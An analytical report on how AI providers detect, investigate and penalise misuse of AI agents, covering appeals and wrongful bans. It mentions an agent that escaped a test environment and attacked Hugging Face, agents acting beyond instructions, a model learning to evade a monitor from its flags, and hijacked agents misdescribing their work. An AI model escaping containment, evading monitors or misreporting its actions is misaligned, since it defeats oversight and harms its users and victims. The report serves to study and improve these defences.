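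The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk, with a correlation of only 0.27 with the risk score. The state-linked espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the campaign's danger to orchestration. The attackers had connected Claude Code to ready-made hacking tools and built software around it, so the agent could run commands, interpret the results and choose the next step with little human involvement.

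An investigator should therefore ask whether a person or a program decides each next step. A person who pastes in requests one at a time is less dangerous than a program that feeds each result back to the agent and keeps running overnight, even if both ask for the same techniques. This advice is plausible, but it rests heavily on one exceptional campaign. ATT&CK has no entry for orchestration, so the study could not count how many other accounts relied on it.

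The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this. If Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching the riskier accounts relative to the others, that alone would explain the whole rise. The researchers also saw more work inside victims' networks in the second half, which suggests that attackers did change their behavior, but that evidence comes from the same caught accounts.

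A sample of caught accounts doesn't directly show what the accounts Anthropic missed were doing. If 1,000 accounts were writing malware, another 1,000 were moving through victims' networks (lateral movement), and Anthropic caught 56% of the first group and 5.4% of the second, it would get the study's figures of 560 and 54. Lateral movement may be rare, or the people who do it may be better at hiding. A provider that tuned its monitors only to find accounts resembling those it had already banned would get better at catching the kind of offender it already catches.

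### How two investigations began and ended

Anthropic's September 2026 report gives a fairly complete account of the chikungunya case, which began when a classifier blocked the grant request in May. Reviewers then noticed that the application described the researchers as civilians, although the work would take place at a military research institute. Even though the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request, Anthropic investigated further and discovered the platform behind it. Before the end of May, it had banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed governments and the other AI companies affected. The investigation therefore took less than a month, but Anthropic does not disclose how long the platform had been running before the first block.

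In the second case, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026. The attacker searched publicly available software packages for exposed API keys, then rotated among the stolen keys so that the malicious traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. Over a month, the campaign targeted 42 organisations and breached at least 14. Anthropic does not disclose what first drew its attention, when, or how quickly it then acted. It says only that in each of its cyber cases it disrupted the activity, improved its safeguards, and shared intelligence where appropriate.

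These omissions make it hard to judge how quickly investigators act. A month of attacks could mean that the monitors flagged nothing for 29 days and a reviewer acted on the thirtieth, or that an alert waited for review for most of that time. A provider would fix the first problem with better monitors and the second with more reviewers. If providers published the dates of the first harmful session, the first flag and the ban, outsiders could tell which problem occurred, and the dates wouldn't reveal how the monitors work.

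### Tips from outside

Some investigations begin with a tip. Anthropic says it learns of suspicious activity from intelligence partners and open sources as well as its own detection tools. The research group All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to an account producing Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. In another case, OpenAI warned that banned users had returned to its platform. Anthropic investigated and found an account writing batches of exactly 50 Kenyan political posts designed to look like the views of ordinary citizens.

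A tip can reveal harm that a provider cannot see, such as a broadcast or a victim's empty bank account. But it might also come from a competitor or a former business partner with a grudge, so the reviewer has to check it against the logs. In the propaganda case, Anthropic did its own review before removing the account.

Victims often don't know which provider to contact. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that a victim sees the agent's actions but not the account behind them, while the provider sees the account but not what the agent did outside the provider's systems. They cite the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by an OpenAI agent that had escaped from a test environment. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed something odd in its test. The attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard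 way to identify OpenAI, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

Their solution is to plant a marker, called a canary, where the agent will read it. An authorised body, such as the police or a website's abuse team, might put a reference code like RMA-7T4Q19 in a support message and note when the agent reads it. The body then asks providers to search their logs from a narrow period for that code. An attacker can filter out strange codes, so the researchers also propose markers made from the content itself, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone in a phone call. Removing these would also remove information the agent needs for its task.

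The method works only if the agent is still active and the provider keeps searchable logs, so zero data retention would largely defeat it. It also can't trace an agent whose operator runs the model on their own machines. A match identifies only the account, so the reviewer still has to determine whether the user, an intruder, a prompt injection or the agent itself caused the activity.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that major US banks had found outside AI agents operating in customers' accounts, and that some appeared to act beyond their instructions. In most cases the customer had given the agent a password, which most banks forbid. One executive said the bank struggled to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent or the agent had gone rogue.

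The report relies on unnamed sources. Morgan Stanley told Mills it had not observed "rogue AI agents" on its platforms, and Reuters could not immediately verify the detections, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). However, the banks' concern is on the record. *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors on 13 October that JPMorgan would not let in just any outside agent.

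A bank and an AI provider could often settle such a case together. Suppose an agent sends $4,000 to a new payee at 14:07. The bank knows who received the money and whether other customers have complained about that payee. The provider may have the customer's instruction and the web page the agent read at 14:06. If the instruction was to pay the electricity bill and the page contained the payee's account number, a prompt injection becomes much more likely than fraud by the customer. But the bank first has to recognise that an agent made the payment and work out whose agent it was. An agent that signs in with the customer's password may look just like the customer.

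## Choosing between a warning, a restriction and a ban

When an investigation ends, the provider has to decide what to do about the account. The owner of the recruitment agency needs no penalty, though the provider might suggest that his agent check with someone before sending files outside the agency. If the evidence points to the account holder, the provider can choose from a range of penalties. Harsher penalties prevent more harm but do more damage to a customer who is innocent.

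### What each penalty does to an agent

| Penalty | What changes for the agent | Nearest measure at a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Nothing, but the user knows the provider has noticed | A call or letter asking about a transaction |
| Required confirmation | It waits for a person's approval before risky steps | A payment held until the customer confirms it |
| Loss of tools | It can still read and write but can't, say, send email | A blocked channel, such as online transfers |
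| Lower usage limits | It does fewer or shorter tasks | A lower daily transfer limit |
| Weaker model | It keeps its tools but fails at harder work | None |
| Stricter refusals | It turns down dual-use work it would do for others | A refusal to pay certain kinds of business |
| Temporary suspension | It stops, along with any scheduled tasks | A frozen account |
| Permanent ban | It stops for good | Account exit, in which the bank ends the relationship |

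The order of severity is only approximate, because it depends on what the user does with the agent. A penetration tester might prefer a week's suspension to months of stricter refusals, while a bookkeeper might never notice the refusals.

Requiring confirmation can hinder large-scale misuse, though it won't stop someone running a single phishing session. If the studio behind the fake dating apps had sent 20 messages to each of its 25,000 targets and needed five seconds to approve each message, the approvals would have taken almost 700 hours. The requirement works only where the provider runs the approval screen, because a customer using the model through an API could write a program that approves everything.

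Removing a tool can be more precise. A provider could stop a spammer's agent from sending email and still let it work on spreadsheets. However, an agent with a command line can write its own program to send email, so the provider might have to remove the command line too, which would make the agent useless for most programming. Switching the account to a weaker model works better against misuse that depends on the model's ability, such as finding new software flaws. It would have done little to stop the dating-app studio, because a much weaker model can write flirtatious messages.

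A bank's penalties are easier to undo than an AI provider's. A bank can hold a payment for a day and then release it, and the customer has usually lost only time. When it closes an account, it normally returns the balance. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, banned consumer users can still log in to export their data, though the company may limit what they can take, depending on the violation. But they lose access to the agent, and a business that has built its routines around one may need weeks to replace it.

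### What providers do

Google publishes the clearest sequence of enforcement steps, for its Gemini API. It may email the customer to understand what they are doing and how to bring it within the rules, then limit their usage, then suspend them temporarily. As a last resort, it may permanently close their access for serious violations. Google says only that it "may" take these steps, so a customer can't count on going through them in order. Closure can also extend to other Google services, which makes a mistaken ban much more harmful.

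When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it used strikes to track each account's cumulative risk, and expert reviewers handled escalated cases. Depending on the product and the circumstances, OpenAI could warn the user, restrict the model's advanced cyber abilities, or suspend or ban the account. It rerouted risky requests, and sometimes all of an account's requests, to GPT-5.2. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, rerouting in effect penalized developers twice, because GPT-5.2 was both stricter about security work and worse at programming.

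With GPT-5.6, OpenAI may also slow down an account that has recently made many requests that look risky. It does this by running an extra safety check on every request from the account, whatever the subject. The user can wait, or retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but weaker model without these checks. API customers can still be suspended from OpenAI's cyber models for seven days, as described earlier.

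OpenAI built a restriction into GPT-6 Astra by training it with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which the company can switch on for accounts it considers high-risk. Astra then refuses most of the dual-use security work it would normally do, and OpenAI's monitors take in more context. A similar setting for biology scored 0.977 out of 1 for safe answers. The score doesn't measure how much legitimate work the setting blocks, which is what matters to a user OpenAI has wrongly classed as high-risk.

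Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says the company may temporarily make its filters more sensitive for users who repeatedly break its rules, and undo this after a period with few or no violations.

Many of these restrictions end on their own, which limits the damage from a mistake even if the customer never complains. But new activity that looks risky can extend OpenAI's extra checks, so they might never end for a security professional whose normal work sets off the monitor. Such a user would need to apply for trusted access.

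### A rule for choosing

A provider can compare penalties by giving each one a score:

score = p·b − (1 − p)·c

Here p is the probability that the account holder is misusing the agent, b is the harm the penalty prevents if they are, and c is the harm it does to them if they are innocent. Doing nothing scores zero, and the provider picks the option with the highest score. The table uses made-up values for b and c.

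| Probability of misuse | Warning (b = 4, c = 1) | Suspension (b = 30, c = 20) | Ban (b = 45, c = 100) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.5 | −15 | −85.5 | Do nothing |
| 30% | 0.5 | −5 | −56.5 | Warning |
| 60% | 2 | 10 | −13 | Suspension |
| 90% | 3.5 | 25 | 30.5 | Ban |

With these values, a warning scores 5p − 1, a suspension 50p − 20 and a ban 145p − 100. A warning scores above zero once p exceeds 0.20. A suspension scores higher than a warning once p exceeds about 0.42, and a ban scores higher than a suspension once p exceeds about 0.84.

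A ban does more good than harm once p exceeds 0.69, but a suspension does better than a ban until p reaches 0.84. A provider that compares a ban only with doing nothing will therefore ban too many people.

Under this rule, an alert by itself justifies little. In the earlier example, 22% of the accounts above the high threshold were offenders, which is barely enough for a warning. At the low threshold the figure was 3.5%, which isn't enough even for a warning. The provider has to investigate before it can justify a suspension.

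If the possible harm is larger, b grows and c stays the same, so each penalty becomes worthwhile at a lower probability.

| Harm averted | Warn from | Suspend from | Ban from |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 20% | 42% | 84% |
| Ten times as much | 2.4% | 6.8% | 35% |
| A hundred times as much | 0.25% | 0.73% | 5.1% |

In the bottom row, the provider following the rule would ban someone who is almost 95% likely to be innocent. Most people would call that unjust, and it is usually unnecessary because the provider can stop the account briefly while it finds out more. With the original values and p at 0.5, a suspension scores 5 and a ban −27.5. The provider could instead hold the account for a day, which we assume gives a reviewer time to establish the truth, and ban it only if the holder is guilty. If the hold lowers the score by 3 when the customer is innocent and the review lowers it by 1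 in every case, this option scores 0.5 × 45 − 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 20, four times as much as the suspension. Real reviews don't always establish the truth, but even a fallible one can be worth a short hold.

The score also depends on who else loses access. If a provider bans an organisation of 60 people because of one offender, it harms 59 innocent colleagues, even if it is certain about the offender. If the harm to each colleague is scored at 100, the total is 5,900 against a benefit of 45, so the ban makes sense only if the harm from the misuse is more than 130 times as large. Blocking only the offender is far better, provided the customer's system identifies users separately. Anthropic can put a whole organisation on hold because of unusual activity, even if a member's own account is in good standing.

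Bans also prevent less harm if offenders come back. If returning users reduced the ban's benefit from 45 to 35, the provider would need to be 94% sure instead of 84% before choosing a ban over a suspension.

Nobody knows the true values of b and c, and p is a reviewer's estimate. There is also little research on the problem. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025), which applies machine learning to it on social networks, found no earlier work on abuse-reduction systems that choose between several penalties under constraints. The rule is still useful because a provider has to write down its assumptions to apply it. A reviewer who wants to ban someone at p = 0.5 then has to explain why the harm is unusually large or why the ban would do unusually little damage.

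### Do gradual penalties work?

The economist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, and found that long-lasting ones tended to punish first offences lightly and repeated ones more severely. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (2020) reports that Kiesler and colleagues applied her insights to online communities and recommended such graduated sanctions as more legitimate and more effective.

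Large platforms now increase penalties for repeated violations. YouTube begins with a warning, then temporarily restricts posting after each strike, and removes a channel after three strikes in 90 days. Facebook also begins with a warning. It temporarily limits particular features after the second to sixth strikes, and blocks posting for longer and longer periods after further strikes.

The main argument for starting with a warning is that many people break a rule once and stop when somebody explains it. Moderation professionals interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) reported this from experience. One suggested giving users about 24 hours to undo a violation before applying a strike. An AI provider could similarly give a customer time to shut down an overactive web scraper before issuing one.

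*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) offers stronger evidence, from Facebook comments. An automated system deleted comments whose scores passed a threshold, so the researchers could compare users just above it with users just below it, who had behaved almost identically. First-time offenders also received a warning, and repeat offenders could not post for 24 hours. Over the next 28 days, repeat offenders above the threshold needed about 0.28 fewer further interventions each (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.48), or roughly one fewer for every four people. But the study didn't test whether a harsher first penalty would have worked better, and people who post nasty comments are not much like professional data thieves.

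Evidence from Wikipedia is less encouraging. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (2019) followed editors after temporary blocks. According to a summary in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), the chance of a further violation rose after a block, though the researchers did not claim that the block was the cause. Administrators may block people whose behaviour is already getting worse. The Wikipedia study also used editors' appeals to gauge whether they thought their blocks were fair, and found that editors who were more involved in the community were less likely to leave.

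Criminologists generally find that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment, which favours prompt, mild penalties over rare, harsh ones. Punishment can also deter onlookers. Researchers proposed that banning spammers from Twitch, a site for live video, would discourage other users from spamming. AI providers can expect much less of this effect, because customers don't see one another's accounts and would learn of a ban only if the provider publicised it.

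Warnings can teach determined offenders which behavior gets flagged. Azarafrooz's rewriting model learned this from a monitor's flags, and an attacker could learn it from warnings, though more slowly.

This effect can make a warning do more harm than good. Suppose 70% of offenders are careless, and a warning prevents each of them from doing 10 units of harm. The other 30% are determined, and the warning helps each of them do 10 more units of harm by hiding better. The average benefit is 7 − 3 = 4, the value of b in the table above. If half the offenders were determined, the average benefit would be zero, and a warning wouldn't be justified even if misuse were certain. Gradual penalties therefore suit spam, scraping and sloppy security testing, where many offenders are careless. They are a poor fit for ransomware, because nearly everyone who deploys it does so deliberately.

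Vague warnings reveal less to attackers but also help innocent users less. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer described building an ordinary tool for exporting account records from their own company's software. Their appeal had already ended, and they asked how developers could do legitimate work without accidentally triggering enforcement. A provider could name the activity that raised concern, for example "software that collects other people's account records", without revealing the exact message, the score or the number of flags. An innocent developer could then explain the project, while an attacker would learn little about how to avoid detection.

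### When to ban immediately

An immediate ban makes sense when the provider is confident that the account holder is responsible, the harm is severe, and the misuse didn't come from misunderstanding the rules. Someone who runs ransomware against a hospital, has an agent produce sexual images of children, or lies about their purpose while seeking help with a biological weapon doesn't need the rules explained. The login-token thieves described earlier needed about 34 hours to do their damage, so a day's notice would have let them do most of it.

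Accounts that a banned user opens under invented identities also warrant an immediate ban, even if each has done little harm. If the provider has identified them correctly, the ban harms no honest customer. Such accounts may make up a large share of those banned. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, and presumably few of their holders had first gone through a series of lesser penalties.

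Severe harm alone doesn't justify a ban. If thieves are using a company's stolen API key, the provider should cancel the key and keep the company as a customer. If the provider can't yet tell the owner from an intruder, it can suspend the account at once and decide later whether to ban it. A security tester who goes beyond what a client has permitted may deserve a suspension, and a ban if it happens again.

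For these reasons, a provider shouldn't promise a warning before every suspension. According to *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, Anthropic does say on one of its help pages that a warning comes first, but that statement concerns reports about illegal content.

### Claude Fable 5's hidden restrictions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a request triggered one of these filters, Anthropic switched the user to an older model and told them so. For requests about developing advanced language models, it tried a restriction that users were not supposed to notice.

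Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the passage of the model's system card that describes how Anthropic would limit its help with some AI development work. If someone asked for help with tasks such as building infrastructure for training large models or designing AI chips, Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective. It could do this by changing the prompt before the model read it, by using steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity that push its behaviour in one direction), or by training a small set of the model's weights to behave differently. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might not have adequate safeguards, and its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models.

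Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported fierce criticism of the policy, including from safety experts who usually side with the company. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to losing access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it lent weight to claims that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. Howard's complaint applies equally to a disclosed restriction, but Lambert's and Ball's were largely about the secrecy.

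Anthropic changed the policy within about a day, and a spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now go visibly to Claude Opus 4.8, and API customers would receive a reason for the refusal. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the restriction entirely. Anthropic kept the restriction and, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, also cited national security, because it didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips.

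Anthropic kept the safeguard hidden to target it more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. Users can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way around it, so the company has to make it robust, which takes time. When Anthropic reversed the policy of secrecy, it warned that users might see more false positives.

A false positive does more damage when the filter is hidden than when it is visible. Suppose a hidden filter wrongly affects 100 researchers, each of whom loses 20 hours looking for a fault in their own work. A visible filter wrongly affects 500, but each loses only two hours switching to another model. The visible filter makes five times as many mistakes but wastes half as many hours, 1,000 rather than 2,000. Some researchers might also never discover the hidden filter, and conclude that a promising method doesn't work. Secrecy harms even people the filter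 never affects, because if nobody knows which 0.03% of requests are affected, people have reason to suspect the filter whenever they get a disappointing answer.

OpenAI had a smaller version of the same problem in February 2026. It had disclosed that it would send some risky traffic to a less capable model, but it didn't reliably tell users when it did so. In *Ask HN* (2026), a Codex subscriber described checking Codex's logs after it slowed down and finding that GPT-5.2 was answering instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. A user's post in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, appears to quote the company's plan to add notifications. Codex later showed a notice when it rerouted a request, and OpenAI now says that retrying with a weaker model is the user's choice.

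Fable's restriction applied to everyone who asked about a topic. The argument against hiding such a restriction is even stronger for penalties on individual accounts, because a customer who doesn't know about a penalty can't correct the behaviour or appeal. Secretly watching a suspect more closely is easier to defend, since it doesn't corrupt their work. Astra's stricter refusals fall somewhere in between. The user can see a refusal, but may not know that another customer would have received an answer.

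Visible switching also has drawbacks. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus is far better than a refusal from Fable. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch. Fewer than 5% therefore did, but for an agent the switch may come in the middle of a job.

### Stopping an agent partway through a task

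Suppose a clinic asks an agent to move 8,000 appointments to a new booking system overnight. The agent closes online booking, copies the appointments in batches, deletes each batch from the old system and then reopens booking. If the provider suspends the account halfway through, patients can't book online, and each system holds only 4,000 of the appointments.

Stopping the agent may also fail to stop the harm. If the agent has already started a script on the customer's machine that copies a stolen database, the script will keep running after the provider closes the account. The provider may have to warn the victim or the company hosting the server as well.

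When OpenAI's background monitor stops Astra, only some users can let it resume after a review. Customers with zero data retention don't always get a detailed explanation of why it stopped, which makes it harder to tell what state the agent left things in. Business customers can have alerts sent automatically to their security teams, who can start repairs without waiting for someone to notice.

Switching to a weaker model halfway through a task could do more damage than a clean stop, because the weaker model understands the job less well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company's apps automatically switch from Fable to Opus and notify the user. In its main API, Anthropic blocks the request by default, gives the reason, and lets the developer choose whether another model should take over. The clinic's developer would probably want the agent to stop, while a student drafting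 an essay would rather have the weaker model.

If there is no sign of an attack in progress, a safer way to stop the clinic's agent would be to:

1. block any new deletions, payments or transfers of data to outsiders immediately;
2. let the agent finish or reverse the batch it is working on, if the monitor judges that step harmless;
3. save the session so that it can resume after a review;
4. send an administrator at the clinic a list of what the agent has changed and what remains, drawn from the log and not from the agent's own account.

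Attackers would exploit a generous grace period. A thief's agent could use its last few minutes to delete evidence or finish copying files, so step 2 should allow only a short list of actions, and none if the agent is already stealing data. A hijacked agent might also misdescribe its work, so the list should come from the log.

The provider can often avoid the problem by choosing when to act. If the evidence concerns last week's sessions and the current task looks harmless, the provider can block new tasks and let the current one finish under close monitoring. In the example above, the harm from suspending an innocent customer was 20, and suspension became the best choice at p = 0.42. If interrupting a task raised that harm to 60, the provider would need to be 69% sure before suspending. Waiting an hour for the task to finish could therefore let the provider suspend the account on weaker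 evidence.

Developers have to prepare for interruptions too, because a provider usually can't tell where it is safe to stop inside someone else's system. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI warns that an error may arrive partway through a streamed answer, so their programs should never run an incomplete command. OpenAI also advises developers of agents that can take sensitive security actions to pause risky steps for human approval, and to block them if no reviewer is available. The clinic's developer could have the agent copy all 8,000 appointments and check the copies before deleting any originals. If the agent were interrupted before the deletion began, the old system would still be complete, and the receptionist would only have to reopen booking.

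## Notice, appeals and wrongful bans

A provider that suspends accounts will sometimes suspend an innocent customer, who is often the first to notice. Whether the provider corrects the mistake depends on what it tells the customer and who reads the customer's reply.

### What a fair process needs

Users of agents need more detail in a suspension notice than users of chatbots, who have at least seen the conversation. Suppose the provider had suspended the recruitment agency whose agent uploaded 6,200 candidates' files one night. If the provider told the owner only that the account had violated the usage policy, he wouldn't know what to explain, because he wasn't watching when it happened. If the provider gave him the time of the upload, the number of files and the name of the site, and asked who had requested the files, he could send back the email that misled his agent.

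Someone who did not make the original decision should review the appeal and have access to the session log. A second reviewer who sees only the original conclusion will probably agree with it. The provider should also commit to a deadline for deciding the appeal. For a business that depends on its agent, a deadline of several weeks is little better than none.

If an appeal succeeds, the provider should restore the customer's login, files, scheduled tasks and unused credits, and refund them for the days they lost. It should also clear the flags that led to the ban. Otherwise the account's accumulated score may get it suspended again within days, and the provider may suspect other accounts merely because they resemble one it wrongly banned.

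OpenAI promises less than this. Its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the company "may" notify users with details and reasons, and that it will reverse its action if an appeal succeeds. It gives no deadline for deciding appeals.

As with warnings, a notice can usually describe the conduct without teaching attackers how to avoid detection. (Banks have a further reason to hold detail back, because US law forbids them to reveal that they have reported a customer to the authorities.)

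This compromise fails when an account is banned for its link to another account. 凤凰网科技's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a ChatGPT subscriber who lost an account in November 2026 over a supposed link to one OpenAI had already closed. The subscriber denied having any other account and said OpenAI rejected the appeal in about an hour. If OpenAI had named the shared feature, such as a payment card, an innocent user could have explained that the card belonged to a parent, but a guilty user would have learned to get a new one. A provider could instead ask who else uses the customer's cards and devices, without saying which of them matched, and compare the answer with its records.

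### What the appeal figures show

Anthropic reported 1,500 successful appeals in its February 2025 update, 1,000 in its August 2025 update, 1,700 in its January 2026 update and 42,000 in its July 2026 update. Each update covers the preceding half-year. The last three columns of the table are calculated from Anthropic's rounded totals.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Bans appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Reversals as a share of bans |
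|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Anthropic overturned about 0.12% of its bans in late 2025, or about 3.3% of those appealed. The wrongful-ban rate is unknown because more than 96% of banned accounts never appealed. Some of these accounts may belong to innocent people who missed the email or moved to a competitor. Many others are probably fake, and their operators replace them instead of appealing. One operator can also account for thousands of bans, as the distillation networks did.

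Estimates of wrongful bans based on the 2026 figures vary widely. If Anthropic's reviewers reversed only mistaken bans, the company wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts in six months, ignoring appeals carried over between periods. If users who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, the number would be about 1.2 million. That is almost certainly too high, since innocent people have more reason to appeal, but the published totals aren't detailed enough to calculate by how much. Reviewers also make mistakes, and if they recognised only half of the wrongful bans they reviewed, the minimum would double to 84,000.

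Anthropic probably banned many more legitimate customers by mistake in 2026, unless it had simply become more willing to admit its mistakes. Bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold from one half-year to the next. If nearly all the additional bans had hit throwaway accounts whose owners never complain, appeals should have risen much less. Fraudsters may have begun appealing in bulk, which an agent would make easy, but reviewers presumably turn down most of them, and reversals rose about 25-fold. A breakdown of bans by reason would help to settle the question, but Anthropic doesn't provide one.

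Some of the people Anthropic bans are paying customers with work in progress. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), Anthropic estimated that customers whose use broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

Anthropic warns on its appeals page that replies are taking longer than usual. At 20 minutes per appeal, the figure used earlier for reviewing an alert, 398,000 appeals would take about 133,000 hours, or about 138 full-time reviewers working for six months. A company of Anthropic's size could afford that many reviewers.

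Social media companies reverse a much larger share of contested decisions. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms in the European Union overturned about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested with them. But those decisions include removing or hiding single posts, so the comparison doesn't show that Anthropic's bans are more accurate. A company can also keep its reversal rate low by rejecting valid appeals.

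OpenAI and Google publish little comparable data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives totals for government requests and child-safety reports but not for bans or appeals. OpenAI does publish enforcement data for the EU, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts some warnings as suspensions, so the suspension figures are not a count of people who lost access. Google does not appear to publish totals for its AI products. The campaign site No AI Lockout collects such disclosures, and its *Public Data. Public Sources* lists only Google's rules and figures for other services, such as search and advertising.

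### Measuring the error by reviewing bans at random

A provider can estimate its wrongful-ban rate by drawing a random sample of bans, whether or not anyone appealed, and investigating each one again. If a review of 1,000 bans finds 30 mistakes, the estimated rate is 3%, and the true rate is probably between about 2% and 4%.

An overall error rate could hide the errors that matter most. Suppose 11 million of the 11.4 million bans were of mass-produced fake accounts, with 0.1% of them mistaken, and 400,000 were of established customers, with 10% mistaken. The overall error rate would be only about 0.45%, even though one in ten of the banned established customers had done nothing wrong. A random sample of 1,000 bans would include only about 35 established customers, too few to measure their error rate well. The provider should therefore sample 1,000 bans from each group, which would estimate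 the 10% rate to within about two percentage points.

Second reviewers who know that every file ended in a ban will tend to look for the guilt that the first reviewer found. To keep their judgments independent, the provider can mix in accounts that it investigated and cleared, remove the original verdicts, and have two people judge each case separately. Reviewing 2,000 bans and 2,000 cleared accounts this way, at 20 minutes per reading, would take about 2,700 hours, or roughly three full-time reviewers for half a year.

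Reviewers should also be allowed to answer that they can't tell, because dual-use work may leave the user's intent unclear and some logs will be gone. If they gave that answer for a large share of bans, it would mean that the provider was banning people on evidence that nobody could check.

### Disputes in 2026

In February 2026 Google cut off people who had connected OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, to Antigravity, its platform for programming with agents. VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage, cutting off OpenClaw users* reports Google's explanation that these users' heavy use of its models through outside tools had degraded service for other customers. Varun Mohan, an engineer at Google DeepMind, called this "malicious usage", but acknowledged that some users hadn't known they were breaking the terms.

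Some users said they had lost their entire Google accounts. Google DeepMind told VentureBeat that it had cut off only their access to Antigravity, and public reports don't show who was right. In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one customer posted a reply that they said Google had sent after a three-week wait. The reply cited a "zero tolerance policy" and said that Google could not reverse the suspension.

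Google could reverse the ban. On 27 February it announced that it was "welcoming back everyone" it had restricted for using third-party tools, according to the blogger DeepakNess. A post in another forum thread, *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?*, announced an automatic unban for all affected accounts. Public anger apparently led to the reversal after individual appeals had failed. In *False Positive ToS Restriction Appeal*, a customer complained that Google's appeal form offered only a checkbox, with no space for an explanation. Such a form can process people who admit breaking a rule, but it is useless to those who say they didn't.

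Many of the users had broken Google's terms, so these restrictions were not wrongful in the narrow sense, and a reversal does not always mean the finding was mistaken. The stronger objection is that Google punished people for a breach they could commit by accident, without first telling them to stop.

Other disputes involved whole organisations. In April 2026 Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost more than 60 Claude accounts at once. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), Anthropic's email did not identify which rule Belo had broken, and Belo could appeal only through an online form. Belo regained access about 15 hours later, after one of its executives, Patricio Molina, complained publicly. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* also reports that the suspension was a false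 positive. Most of the story comes from Molina's posts, so it isn't clear what triggered the suspension or whether his complaint sped up the review.

The customer is the only source for a second case. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, alpinisme, an employee of an agricultural technology company, wrote that about 70 colleagues woke up to suspension emails. Each email invited its recipient to appeal individually, so the author assumed the problem was personal until the others compared notes. They wondered whether conversations about fertiliser had caused the suspensions. A day and a half later, nobody had replied to them.

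The same post describes a billing problem. The company's separate API account kept working and sent a renewal bill, but its administrators could no longer see usage or charges because Anthropic had banned their email addresses. If a stolen key had caused the suspension, the thief could have kept spending without the administrators seeing the charges. A provider that suspends an organisation should leave at least one administrator able to read the logs, cancel keys and stop payments, provided that person isn't the suspect. Anthropic now describes a somewhat better process for organisations on hold, in which members see which organisation it has paused and can click a button to request a review.

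OpenAI acknowledged on its status page that a fault had caused some accounts to be "incorrectly suspended", and said it was restoring access and correcting subscriptions and credits. Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026) dates the incident to 5 June and lists it as lasting 2 hours and 42 minutes. When a provider makes the same mistake on many accounts, it can correct them all without waiting for appeals.

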